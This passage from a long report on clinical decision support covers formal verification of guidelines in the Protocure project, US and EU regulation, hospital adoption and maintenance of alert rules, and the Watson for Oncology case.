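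In *silent running*, the rule runs on real patients but nobody sees its advice. The Yale kidney trial did this for half of its patients, as a comparison group. A hospital can do the same before it switches a rule on, and compare the hidden alerts with patients' charts. It also needs to check patients for whom the rule did not trigger, which takes more charts than one might expect. Suppose that reviewers read 300 such charts and find no missed case. If the rule were really missing 1% of these patients, the chance of 300 clean charts would be

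$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

or about 5%. The review therefore makes a miss rate above 1% unlikely, but among 20,000 patients even 1% would be 200 people.

### Protocure

A rule with 20 yes-or-no conditions has over a million possible combinations, too many to test by hand, but a formal proof can cover them all. Protocure, a European research project, applied formal proof to whole guidelines. Its motto, given in *Project objectives*, was "protocol ~ program". A guideline is a set of instructions for what to do in given circumstances, much like a program, so methods for proving programs correct might also work on guidelines.

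In *Improving medical protocols by formal methods* (2006), ten Teije, Marcos and colleagues chose two respected guidelines. One was a Dutch guideline for family doctors on type 2 diabetes. The other was an American guideline on jaundice in healthy newborns, in which a pigment called bilirubin builds up in the blood. Very high levels can damage the nervous system, and the usual treatment is phototherapy, placing the baby under special lights.

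The researchers first rewrote each guideline in Asbru, the planning language with detailed timing. The ten pages on jaundice became about 40 plans. They then translated these plans into the logic of KIV, a theorem prover, or program that helps people construct mathematical proofs and checks every step. They wrote down properties that a good guideline should have and tried to prove them.

Before they had proved anything, they had found 61 anomalies:

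| | Ambiguous | Incomplete | Inconsistent | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaundice | 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 4 | 38 | 0 | 2 |

The jaundice guideline lists a "rapid" rise in bilirubin as a warning sign without defining rapid. It is meant for healthy newborns, and its definition of healthy excludes babies with jaundice in their first 24 hours, but elsewhere it gives advice for those babies.

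People found all 61 problems without the theorem prover, while rewriting the text in Asbru, which forced them to fill in every condition. A hospital could probably get much of this benefit by having someone write a guideline out precisely, although ten Teije and colleagues expect a less formal language to reveal fewer problems.

### What the theorem prover added

One property concerned the guideline's aim that intensive phototherapy should lower bilirubin by at least 1 mg/dL within four to six hours. KIV proved automatically, in more than a thousand steps, that this aim has been met whenever the treatment plan is still running at that point. The proof does not show that phototherapy works, because the plan includes an instruction to stop if bilirubin has not fallen. If the plan is still running, the baby's bilirubin must have fallen. The team calls this property "easy" for that reason.

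The other example was more informative. A separate group of jaundice specialists had published standards for good care, one of which limits blood tests after phototherapy:

```
ALWAYS:  IF   phototherapy has stopped
         AND  one new bilirubin result has arrived
         THEN no further bilirubin result arrives
```

The guideline does not meet this standard. The team found a counterexample in which a baby has phototherapy once and is then observed for more than 24 hours. The guideline calls for a new measurement every 12 to 24 hours, so this baby can have two measurements. The researchers could complete the proof only after adding three assumptions: bilirubin is normal when phototherapy stops, observation lasts less than 24 hours, and bilirubin is still normal afterwards. Medical experts agreed that these assumptions hold for most newborns. The failed proof showed for which babies the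 guideline and the standard conflict, and this exception could be added to the guideline.

This work took over a person-year for two guidelines and a handful of properties, and it required a medical expert, a specialist in Asbru and a specialist in KIV. Ten Teije and colleagues expected later projects to take less work, since up to 80% of the translation from Asbru to KIV could be automated. But they also note that most guidelines are revised only every five years while medical knowledge grows faster, so a proof may soon apply to an outdated guideline.

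The paper's abstract reports that experts judged the anomalies serious, but the results are more mixed. The three experts considered most of the jaundice problems clinically minor, though one thought that some showed careless drafting. They considered about half of the diabetes problems very serious and one extremely serious.

A proof is also reliable only if the formal model matches the guideline. Several of the team's early proof attempts failed because of errors in the model, and the team would not have noticed a misreading of the guideline that left the property true. A proof about the written guideline does not show whether a hospital's record system has the right drug codes.

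### Safety rules that watch the system

Protocure checked the guidelines, not a system's advice about particular patients. John Fox, who led the development of PROforma, and Subrata Das argue in *Safe and Sound* (2000) that such checks cannot be enough, because nobody can foresee every combination of patient, disease and treatment. They say a system should also have explicit safety rules, separate from the rules that choose a treatment, and should test its recommendations against them as it runs.

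Engineers call this arrangement a *safety bag*. In Elektra, an Austrian railway signalling system from the late 1980s, one channel works out the commands for signals and points, and a separate rule-based channel checks each command before it takes effect. A medical version might contain this rule:

```
IF    the system proposes a treatment
AND   the treatment can damage an organ
AND   a current treatment can damage the same organ
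THEN  withhold the proposal and show the conflict
```

If a patient is receiving cisplatin, a cancer drug that can harm the kidneys, this rule would stop the system from proposing gentamicin, which can also harm them. The rule's author did not have to think of that pair, because the rule covers any two treatments whose risks are in the knowledge base, including drugs that come on the market later. Ten Teije and colleagues describe related research that uses general safety principles to generate specific safety clauses for new treatment plans. Experts can also review a short list of such principles much more easily than hundreds of treatment rules.

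The safety rules usually rely on the same patient record as the rest of the system, so if the cisplatin is missing from it, both will be wrong. Rules that only veto proposals also cannot detect a treatment the system should have proposed but did not.

A more basic difficulty is that medicine often has no safe default, whereas a railway can stop its trains when in doubt. Withholding an antibiotic from a patient with a severe infection may be more dangerous than the drug's risk to the kidneys, and the block on warfarin showed that such delays happen. A good safety rule would have to weigh both risks, which would make it a treatment rule that needs the same validation as any other. Fox and Das make an engineering argument, and a trial would have to show whether such rules reduce harm to patients.

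### The four American criteria

Since 2016, US law has excluded some decision support from the definition of a medical device. The FDA explains how it interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to the law firm Covington, software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
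2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

Software that fails any of the criteria for exclusion is a medical device, and its developer may need the FDA's permission to sell it. Software for patients always fails, because the exclusion covers only advice to professionals.

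The FDA issued its current guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, and still listed it as final in September 2026. The guidance replaced a stricter version from 2022. Its best-known change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA took the plural "recommendations" in the law to mean that software had to offer a list of options, which was awkward for developers when only one option made medical sense. The FDA now will not enforce its device rules in such cases if the software meets the other criteria.

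Lawyers describe this change differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* treats software with a single recommendation as potentially exempt. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA still considers it a device but is choosing not to regulate it. Covington reads the guidance the same way. Developers can sell their product either way, but the FDA could reverse that choice more easily than it could withdraw an exemption in law. The FDA also has not defined when only one option is "clinically appropriate".

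### A readable rule and an opaque score

Two examples are the metformin warning and an imaginary risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A neural network calculates the score from a continuous heart trace and hundreds of items in the patient's record, then displays "82% risk of sepsis within six hours".

| Criterion | Metformin warning | Sepsis score |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Meets it: the eGFR is a single reported result | Fails: it analyses a continuous trace |
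| Medical information | Meets it | Doubtful: the relevance of some inputs may not be well established |
| Recommendations to a professional | Meets it, or benefits from the new leniency: "avoid metformin" is the only option below 30 | Fails: it makes a specific, urgent prediction about one patient |
| Basis open to review | Meets it, if the screen shows the eGFR, its date, the limit and the source | Fails: nobody can follow the calculation, and there is little time |

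Whether the FDA regulates prediction software can depend on its inputs and how far ahead it predicts, not simply on whether it uses readable rules or an opaque model. Gonzalez and Newberger describe one of the FDA's examples, software that it does not intend to regulate, which predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software used genetic variants of unproven relevance, or predicted an event in the next 24 hours, it would need review. A learned model that gives health professionals a longer-range prediction from familiar inputs could therefore go unregulated.

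Software can be regulated as a medical device even if its rules are easy to read. Anyone can check in seconds a rule that calls a doctor at once if a patient has a fever, a fast pulse and a high white cell count. But the FDA holds that software for time-critical decisions does not give the clinician enough time to review its advice independently. The guidance does not define "time-critical", though Cooley mentions a response within 24 hours as an example. On that reading, a system like ePNa, which advises on which antibiotic to give in the emergency department, might well count as a device.

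The exemption does not guarantee quality either. HL7's sample rule for gentamicin is easy to read but contains a dosing mistake. Cooley notes that the FDA counts software without verification and validation as a device, so a developer should have tested such a rule. But developers normally decide for themselves whether their software qualifies, and the FDA does not inspect exempt software before release.

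### Can clinicians really review the advice?

How the law applies depends on what the software is intended to let a clinician do, not on whether busy clinicians actually do it. A physician can properly review the metformin warning just by looking at the eGFR and its date. But reviewing 40 alerts in a day at 30 seconds each would take 20 minutes, and many of those alerts would be irrelevant.

For a learned score, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the inputs and the algorithm. To avoid overloading the reader, the 2026 guidance accepts a summary of the general approach, with further detail available on request. This is sensible, but a physician who knows how a model works in general may still be unable to check its answer for one patient. For example, a physician may know that a score uses age, blood pressure and 30 other items but be unable to tell whether a result of 82% should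 have been 40%.

The FDA worries about *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily. Cooley objects that the agency supports this concern with a single article from 2004, published by an aerospace institute. That is weak evidence for a rule about medicine, but the confident wrong diagnoses in the RaDaR trial suggest that the concern is reasonable.

This safeguard also cannot reveal missing alerts, such as the thyroid reminders, because they leave the clinician with no advice to review.

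### Disclosure in certified record systems

Another American agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), had tried to make such information available to hospitals. ONC certifies electronic health records, and hospitals need certified records to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, it required a label, often called a model card, for predictive tools in these records.

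ONC's rules separated predictive decision support from "evidence-based" decision support, which included ordinary alerts and guideline rules. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) describes predictive tools as those whose algorithms or models derive relationships from training or example data. The label for a predictive tool had 31 items, including who paid for it, what data it learned from, how well it performed and what its known risks were. Developers also had to manage those risks.

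ONC has abolished both duties in its HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets the main changes to take effect 60 days after publication, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives the date as 28 December. The old requirements therefore still apply in early December. ONC had proposed dropping 34 certification criteria and dropped only 14, but it kept its plan to remove the labels.

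Hand-written rules may also lose their labelling requirements. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists the paragraphs that ONC removed. One of them had also contained a shorter set of items for evidence-based rules, such as the guideline behind the rule, who had turned it into software and when they had last revised it. If ONC removed the whole paragraph, a certified record no longer has to show any of this. To judge whether a rule about metformin is current, a reader mainly needs its source and date.

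ONC's main reason for removing the labels was that clinicians rarely opened them during care. This is also evidence against relying on clinicians' review as a safeguard. Most of the public comments opposed the removal. Nonalgorithmic reports that some commenters thought the labels were really for the hospital staff who choose and oversee software. This seems right, since a committee that spends a week on a product has time to use information that a doctor couldn't take in within 30 seconds.

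Nonalgorithmic concludes that for many tools outside the FDA's review, the only remaining federal safeguard is the rule against discrimination. This is slightly overstated, because a developer who wants the FDA's exemption must still let clinicians see the basis of the advice. But that duty is looser than the 31 items, and it doesn't require anyone to keep checking a model's performance after release.

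### The European Union

European device law has no exemption for software whose advice a clinician can check. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software is a medical device if it compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor wants to prescribe and detects contraindications, interactions and excessive doses. The amoxicillin warning could therefore be regulated as a device in the EU even if it is exempt in the United States.

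Rule 11 of the EU's medical device regulation then sorts software by the harm that could follow from a decision based on it:

| Possible result of the decision | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible harm | III |
| Serious harm, or an operation | IIb |
| Other decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |

An independent body must assess the manufacturer's evidence before software in class IIa or higher goes on sale. The class does not depend on whether the software uses rules or a neural network. Read literally, Rule 11 could put even the metformin warning in class III, because lactic acidosis can kill. Official guidance is less strict because it also bases the class on how ill the patients are and how directly the software determines their treatment. Hospitals that write rules for their own use can avoid the full procedure under certain conditions, for example if no equivalent product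 is on the market. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that would move some software into lower classes.

The AI Act adds a second set of duties, and whether they apply does depend on how the software works. The Act's introductory text describes AI as including "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", but excludes systems based on rules that people alone have defined to carry out operations automatically. These two statements are hard to reconcile. For example, people wrote all of MYCIN's rules, yet the Commission's guidelines on the definition, which do not bind the courts, count early medical expert systems as AI.

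The Act is probably best read as covering software that draws inferences from stored knowledge, but not software that simply carries out an instruction. On this reading, it would cover MYCIN, which chained hundreds of rules together, but not a single line of code that displays a message when the eGFR is below 30. The amoxicillin warning falls somewhere between, because the engine has to infer from the ontology that amoxicillin is a penicillin. It would be odd if a hospital could avoid the Act by replacing that ontology with a hand-made list of penicillins, which is more likely to have gaps.

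The Act, as passed in 2024, classes AI as "high-risk" if it is in a medical device that needs independent assessment. The developer must manage risks, keep records, document the system and provide for human oversight. A system that was never trained is exempt from the requirements for training data but must still meet those for test data. Some systems for triaging emergency patients are high-risk even if they are not medical devices.

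None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a rule-based system in a European hospital is regulated mainly under medical device law.

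## Why do hospitals struggle to buy these systems and keep them working?

Even after a supplier can legally sell a system, a hospital has to find the money for it, connect it to patients' records, get clinicians to use it and revise its rules for as long as it runs. MYCIN's builders never connected it to patients' records. Hospitals today have electronic records, but different departments usually handle these tasks, and a system that gives sound medical advice can fail at any of them.

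### The 101 factors

Böhm-Hustede and colleagues searched for reviews of what helps or hinders the adoption of decision support. They found 30, which covered 721 studies, and combined the findings into a list of 101 factors. Böhm-Hustede and colleagues report that these six came up most often:

| Factor | Reviews that mention it (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Usability | 22 |
| Usefulness and perceived benefits | 22 |
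| Organisational readiness (equipment and resources) | 21 |
| Training | 21 |
| Trust | 20 |
| Fit with clinicians' workflow | 20 |

As they point out, such counts show how often researchers report a factor, not how strongly it affects adoption. Each review counts a factor once, whether it ended projects or only annoyed a few users. The counts also depend on whom researchers ask. Few clinicians see the contract or the budget, so interviews with them will probably reveal more about usability than about price. The list also isn't specific to knowledge-based systems, since only one of the 30 reviews was limited to them and nine were about AI or other data-driven systems.

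Kouri and colleagues analysed 58 versions of decision support from published trials to find which features went with greater use. Clinicians used a system more if its developers had checked beforehand that the necessary patient data were available and of good quality, and if the project had also dealt with other obstacles to the recommended care, such as the price of a drug. Training and usability, both near the top of the list of 101, had no clear link with use. The analysis was exploratory and its estimates are rough (the odds of use were between 1.3 and 9 times as high when developers had checked the data), but the first result makes sense. The vaccination alert for patients without a spleen failed because nobody had checked how often the problem list recorded that the spleen was missing.

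### How much do clinicians use the systems?

Kouri and colleagues pooled 55 trials of systems that clinicians were free to ignore. On average, clinicians used the systems 34.2% of the times they could have (95% confidence interval 23.2 to 47.1%). Böhm-Hustede and colleagues cite this study for the claim that only 34.2% of systems were adopted in practice, but the figure measures how often clinicians used systems already available to them. It does not show how many hospitals buy such systems.

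The average also combines different measures of use. Use was 26.1% in trials that counted single events such as alerts, 32.9% in those that counted patients, and 65.6% in those that counted clinicians who had used the system at least once. Only 55 of 443 otherwise eligible trials reported use. Kouri and colleagues suspect the true level is lower, because researchers are more likely to report good figures than bad ones. Developers also co-wrote 48 of the 55 studies, and most hospitals don't have access to the developers.

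The closest figure to an adoption rate for hospitals comes from EMRAM, a scale of "digital maturity" that runs from stage 0 to stage 7. Böhm-Hustede and colleagues treat stage 6 as the point where a hospital has advanced decision support.

| Hospitals | Number assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NHS trusts, 2024 | 130 | 10% at stage 6 or 7 |
| German hospitals, 2024 | 1,584 | 92% at stage 0 or 1 |
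| US hospitals, 2019 | 1,026 | 15.8% at stage 6 or 7 |
| US hospitals, 2018–19 | 2,247 | 8.7% at stage 6 or 7, 88% at stage 0 |

The American figures come from *Digital Maturity as a Predictor of Quality and Safety Outcomes* (Snowdon, Hussein and colleagues, 2024) and *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services* (Snowdon, Hussein and colleagues, 2026). They differ partly because the larger sample contains more rural hospitals. Neither sample represents the whole country, and both are old.

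The scale measures decision support only indirectly because it rates the whole record system. A hospital stays at stage 0 until its laboratory, pharmacy, imaging and cardiology systems all feed into the record, so it could have working allergy warnings and still score 0 because its cardiology system isn't connected. The 88% therefore does not mean that 88% of hospitals have no decision support. That reading would also be hard to reconcile with the estimate that about 40% of US hospitals had advanced decision support in 2017.

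Low scores do reflect a real obstacle, since a rule can't use a result that exists only on paper. Düvel, Lampe and colleagues (2025) interviewed intensive care physicians at three German clinical centres for *An AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Antibiotic Therapy in Sepsis (KINBIOTICS)*. The physicians were keen on the idea of decision support but saw poor digital equipment as the main barrier. One said the hospital still did a lot of its work on paper. The tool in that study was a learned model, but a rule-based system would have lacked the same data.

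### A purchase, step by step

Suppose that a hospital is considering an outside service that checks prescriptions against patients' kidney function (the hospital and the sums here are invented).

A purchase starts with someone asking for a system, and they may ask for kidney software when the hospital needs another pharmacist. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital, where the thyroid reminder had failed years earlier. Fifteen were clinicians who receive alerts, and seven helped to approve, design or maintain them. The second group said that new alerts were often a reaction to an accident or a new regulation, and that managers preferred software because it is harder to change how people work. For example, the hospital used an alert to make clinicians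 complete patients' medication lists, which was cheaper than hiring pharmacy technicians to help.

The hospital that pays for a system may not be the one that saves money. Suppose the service costs $60,000 a year and prevents four admissions, each of which would have cost an insurer $20,000. The insurer saves $80,000, which is more than the fee, but the hospital pays the fee and, if insurers pay it per admission, also loses the income from four admissions. An organisation with a fixed budget for its patients' care, such as the NHS, keeps more of the savings. These systems also take up clinicians' time. Khan and Schnipper cite a large health system in which 53,106 pop-ups a month took up about 71 hours of clinicians' work. That is less than five seconds per pop-up, so the total time is modest, but it also suggests that clinicians give most pop-ups little thought.

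Security staff and lawyers then review the proposal. The service will receive prescriptions and test results, so they need to know where the supplier stores this data, who can see it and what happens after a breach. Much of this work is the same for a small tool as for a large one, which gives an advantage to suppliers that the hospital already uses.

Technical staff must connect the service to the patient record system, match the laboratory's codes to those used in the rules, and decide where the advice will appear. Clinicians can be wary of suppliers' promises that this will be easy. Morse, Reale and colleagues interviewed 13 clinicians at four American centres about a tool that finds decision aids for patients (*Clinician Needs and Requirements for a Decision Aid Navigator*, 2025). All 13 wanted the tool built into the record system. One said that outside suppliers always claim their products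 are seamless, and that "busy clinicians don't fall for the seamless talk."

Next, the hospital tests the system locally. The Brigham, for example, runs new alerts silently for a few weeks, sometimes up to a month, to see how often they trigger and whether they are accurate. This catches a rule that triggers for the wrong patients, but it would have missed the amiodarone fault, which took a year to show.

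The contract should settle who updates the rules, how quickly, and whether the hospital can keep its own changes and alert logs if it leaves. The hospital has little basis for deciding whether to renew unless someone has measured whether the alerts changed care. Clinicians at the Brigham judged alerts by that standard, but administrators counted an alert as successful if it worked as designed, and one staff member called an acceptance rate of even 20% "really good".

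### What the record supplier allows

Most American hospitals now run a commercial record system. Snowdon and colleagues report that 98% of hospitals took part in a federal incentive programme that began in 2009 and paid them $21.8 billion to adopt electronic records. The programme led hospitals to adopt electronic records quickly, but they were slower to use the more advanced functions.

A hospital's choice of decision support depends heavily on what its record system makes easy to build. At the Brigham, pop-ups were among the cheapest and easiest kinds to build, though clinicians resent them most. Staff said they had difficulty making the system offer a default dose suited to the patient's age and kidney function, so it warned the physician after the order instead. Yet the system in Boston's primary care practices had adjusted default doses for kidney function more than a decade earlier,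 so the obstacle is the particular product or its local setup rather than the state of technology.

Another difficulty with gentler forms of advice, such as a note in the chart, is that clinicians may not see them. One physician who helps design the hospital's decision support said he could show at least ten ways to look up which drugs a patient had received. A note on one of those screens won't reach clinicians who use the other screens, whereas a pop-up reaches everyone.

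Outside suppliers provided most of the Brigham's current alerts as a bundle, without ranking them by importance. Khan and Schnipper cite earlier research in which ranking drug-interaction alerts by severity led clinicians to accept more of the serious ones. Hospitals can often make such changes, but many customise little once the system is running because they lack the staff. Khan and Schnipper's evidence comes from one hospital, and most of the roughly 450 people they invited did not reply, so people with strong feelings about alerts may be overrepresented.

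Hospitals can rely less on the supplier by using outside services that support CDS Hooks. *A Standards‐Based, Cloud‐Hosted CDS System for Gonorrhea Treatment and HIV Screening* describes a single set of centrally stored rules that served several sites. One site chose not to display advice about drugs that prevent HIV, and the service filtered it out there without a separate copy of the rules. But the record system still controls how the advice appears on the screen.

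### Who keeps the rules up to date?

A metformin rule can go out of date when the FDA revises its limits for the drug, a manufacturer launches a new combination tablet, or the laboratory changes its formula for kidney function. A drug-database supplier might handle the new tablet, but someone at the hospital has to notice the other two changes and work out which rules they affect. When the Brigham's chief medical office updated its policy on contrast dye for scans, comparing the policy with the existing alerts took months. Questions can wait a month for a committee to meet, and the committee may then pass them to another.

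Published cost estimates vary widely. Khan and Schnipper cite a study in which 94 new drug alerts cost between $252 and $518 each to create, plus 10–20% of that every year for maintenance. For a hospital with 2,000 similar alerts, maintenance alone would cost between about $50,000 and $207,000 a year. Other rules take far more work. *Clinical Decision Support to Increase Emergency Department Naloxone Coprescribing* describes a reminder to prescribe naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. The reminder took a specialist 70 hours, including meetings. At an assumed $75 an hour, that comes to $5,250, about ten times the higher estimate for a drug alert. Drug alerts are cheaper partly because many can share a template. The naloxone rule has needed no changes so far, and the health system reviews it once a year.

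Removing an alert can be harder than adding one. Each month the Brigham's information staff look for alerts that clinicians rarely accept, usually 1% of the time or less. They must then consult the committee that approved the alert, which is often reluctant to drop it. The hospital retires between zero and two of its thousands of alerts a month.

*A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use*, covering 67 papers, found reports of clinicians working around a system's limitations five years after its introduction. A hospital that evaluates a system only in its first year will miss these later workarounds.

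### Attempts to share the work

If thousands of hospitals need the same metformin rule, having one group write and maintain it would be cheaper. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has paid for several attempts at this. *AHRQ's digital healthcare research program* describes two under way by 2008. The Clinical Decision Support Consortium brought hospitals and software suppliers together to define good practice, and GLIDES turned guidelines on childhood obesity and asthma into working tools.

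The largest was CDS Connect, a public library of rules written in shared formats such as Clinical Quality Language. It included a tool that let people without programming skills write rules. According to AHRQ's *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Connect*, the project ran from September 2016 to August 2024 and cost $15.9 million. The library and the tool went offline on 28 April 2025. Development continues through HL7 as a "community edition" with new tools.

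AHRQ's *CDS Connect 2024 Final Report* (2024) shows what the upkeep involved. In the last contract year, the team fixed security weaknesses, updated the underlying software, and reviewed eight implementation guides and their rules. One guide, on aspirin to prevent heart disease, shows why reviews are necessary. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues national advice on prevention, began to recommend against starting aspirin for this purpose at 60 or older. A hospital that had copied an earlier version of the rule and stopped checking for updates would have kept giving the old advice.

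It is hard to judge how much the library achieved. People opened 172 accounts for the writing tool that year, but 45% were for university coursework. AHRQ was still planning ways to measure how much people used the rules and what effect they had, so the project ended without good evidence to defend its budget.

Popularity might not have saved it. AHRQ also ran the National Guideline Clearinghouse, a free database of medical guidelines that closed in July 2018. Advisory Board (2018) reports that the database had about 200,000 visitors a month and a yearly budget of $1.2 million, or roughly 50 cents a visit. The American Hospital Association's *ECRI Institute launches clinical practice guidelines portal* explains that the database's funding had expired and that ECRI, which had maintained it, then opened its own portal. Hospitals benefit from a shared library whether or not they help to pay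 for it, so each has reason to wait for others to pay.

### Watson for Oncology and MD Anderson

IBM promoted Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for cancer patients, as AI that could draw new insights from masses of data. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the medical news site STAT published in Scientific American, reports that the advice actually came from a couple of dozen physicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. A later STAT article, reposted by the AI Incident Database, adds that only one or two doctors trained the system for each type of cancer. They used invented cases, so its recommendations reflected their own preferences instead of patterns in real patients' records.

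Watson was partly knowledge-based. Like MYCIN, it got its knowledge from a few experts, but they supplied much of it as training cases. As far as the reports show, a hospital that disagreed with Watson's advice had no rule to look up and edit.

In July 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM documents about Watson that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" (quoted in Fortune, 2018). IBM replied that this picture was neither accurate nor up to date, and that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products. Memorial Sloan Kettering said that the unsafe advice came from system testing and had not gone to real patients (Advisory Board, 2018), and there is no evidence that Watson harmed anyone.

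According to the Daily Dot, the cancer centre also defended the invented cases by arguing that treatment standards change too fast for old records to be a good guide. A model trained on old records will indeed tend to recommend old treatments, but invented cases leave other hospitals dependent on the judgement of one institution. The same article mentions a study in which Watson agreed with a hospital's panel of cancer specialists on more than 90% of breast cancer decisions. If the specialists would have chosen the same treatments anyway, Watson could have changed fewer than one decision in ten, and the study did not show whether those changes would have been improvements. IBM sold much of its health data business in 2022.

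MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston worked with IBM on a separate system, the Oncology Expert Advisor. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) reports that the centre spent $62.1 million before abandoning the system, and that an audit found the centre had skirted the University of Texas System's purchasing rules. Databahn's *MD Anderson IBM Watson* quotes the auditors' finding that the project had not gone through the usual IT approval process. Press coverage at the time also reported that nobody had connected the tool to the new record system the hospital adopted in 2016.

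The auditors examined how the hospital bought the system and did not assess the quality of its advice. The Advisor also relied on Watson's language software to read records and medical literature, so its failure is weak evidence about rule-based systems. The failure does show why the slow reviews are useful, because normal approval would have given the hospital's technical staff an early chance to ask how the tool would work with the upcoming change of record system.

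### The imaging mandate

The US government tried to overcome low use by making decision support compulsory. The Protecting Access to Medicare Act of 2014 required clinicians to consult approved software before ordering a CT, MRI or nuclear medicine scan for an outpatient covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly serves people over 65. Like the software in the MIDAS trial, it would compare the request with published criteria. A clinician could order the scan whatever the result, but Medicare would not pay for it unless the claim recorded the consultation.

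This penalised the wrong party. The physician who ordered the scan had to consult the software, but the radiologist or hospital that performed it would lose the payment if the physician did not. Proof of the consultation had to pass from one organisation's record system to another's billing system, and then to Medicare. The agency that runs Medicare never found a practical way to check that proof as claims came in.

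The requirement was due to start in 2017, but a test period without penalties began only in January 2020, and the government repeatedly postponed the penalties. In November 2023 the agency announced that it was pausing the programme and withdrawing its regulations from 1 January 2024. It could not repeal the law, which only Congress can do.

The criteria also had gaps. In a Medicare demonstration project that began in 2011, the software found no relevant criteria for about two-thirds of the scans that clinicians ordered. Requiring clinicians to consult the software for those scans would have taken time and produced no advice.

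### Who is liable?

A physician generally owes a patient reasonable care whatever the software displays, so following a wrong recommendation is not a complete defence. Dismissing a correct warning may also look negligent afterwards, especially since the record system logs the dismissal. Hospitals can be liable for how they choose and maintain software, and suppliers can be liable for its defects. Few cases have dealt with a faulty rule, so it is less clear how courts would divide the blame for one.

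In 2009 Ross Koppel and David Kreda described in the medical journal *JAMA* how American suppliers of medical record software used "hold harmless" clauses in their contracts to pass liability to customers, even for faults in the software. The suppliers argued that a trained clinician stands between the software and the patient. This argument is reasonable for a recommendation the clinician can see and check, but much weaker for an alert that fails to appear.

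European law will soon be stricter for suppliers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured patient has to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Anyone who substantially modifies a product can take on the manufacturer's liability, so a hospital may need legal advice before it rewrites a supplier's rules.

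Fear of blame also affects which alerts clinicians see. Khan and Schnipper observe that suppliers want a complete set of alerts so that nobody can fault them for an omission. Hospital committees worry about accidents and criticism from inspectors, and one member said that they tend to prefer too many alerts to too few. This is understandable, because if a patient is harmed after a hospital switches off an alert, people can identify both the patient and the committee responsible. The blame usually falls on the physician when a vital warning is overlooked among many useless ones.

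### Is low adoption reasonable?

Hospitals have good reasons for caution. On average, decision support gets the recommended care to about six more patients in every hundred, and the evidence that it improves their health is much weaker. Each new system costs money, needs upkeep and adds more alerts. A hospital that declined to buy Watson for Oncology in 2016 made a sensible decision. Clinicians may also have sound reasons for not using these systems. Böhm-Hustede and colleagues cite a survey in which 81.2% of kidney specialists rarely or never used the decision support available to them, and specialists probably need general advice least.

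However, the benefits may be small partly because clinicians use the systems so little. If a system improves care only when someone uses it, and clinicians use it a third of the time, full use might help about 17 patients in every hundred instead of six. That estimate is optimistic, because clinicians probably already use the advice where it helps most. It also combines figures for benefit and use from different sets of trials.

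Better-equipped hospitals seem to be safer. Snowdon and colleagues found that the odds of a higher safety grade were 3.25 times as high for hospitals at stage 6 or 7 as for those at stage 0. But part of this difference is built into the measures, because hospitals earn credit towards the grade for electronic ordering and barcode checks, which they also need to reach the top stages. Well-run hospitals may also be better at both safety and computing. Snowdon and colleagues also found that hospitals serving the most deprived areas were 4.6 percentage points less likely to reach stage 6 or 7, after adjustment for size, location and ownership. This gap seems to reflect a shortage of resources more than a considered judgement about the evidence.

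Hospitals can be justified in not buying a new system when the evidence for it is modest, but that does not justify failing to review the alerts they already have. If clinicians accept an alert only 1% of the time, a hospital guided by evidence would switch it off or find out why they ignore it. At the Brigham, the information systems specialist admitted that staff had neglected to check after six months whether each alert was working.
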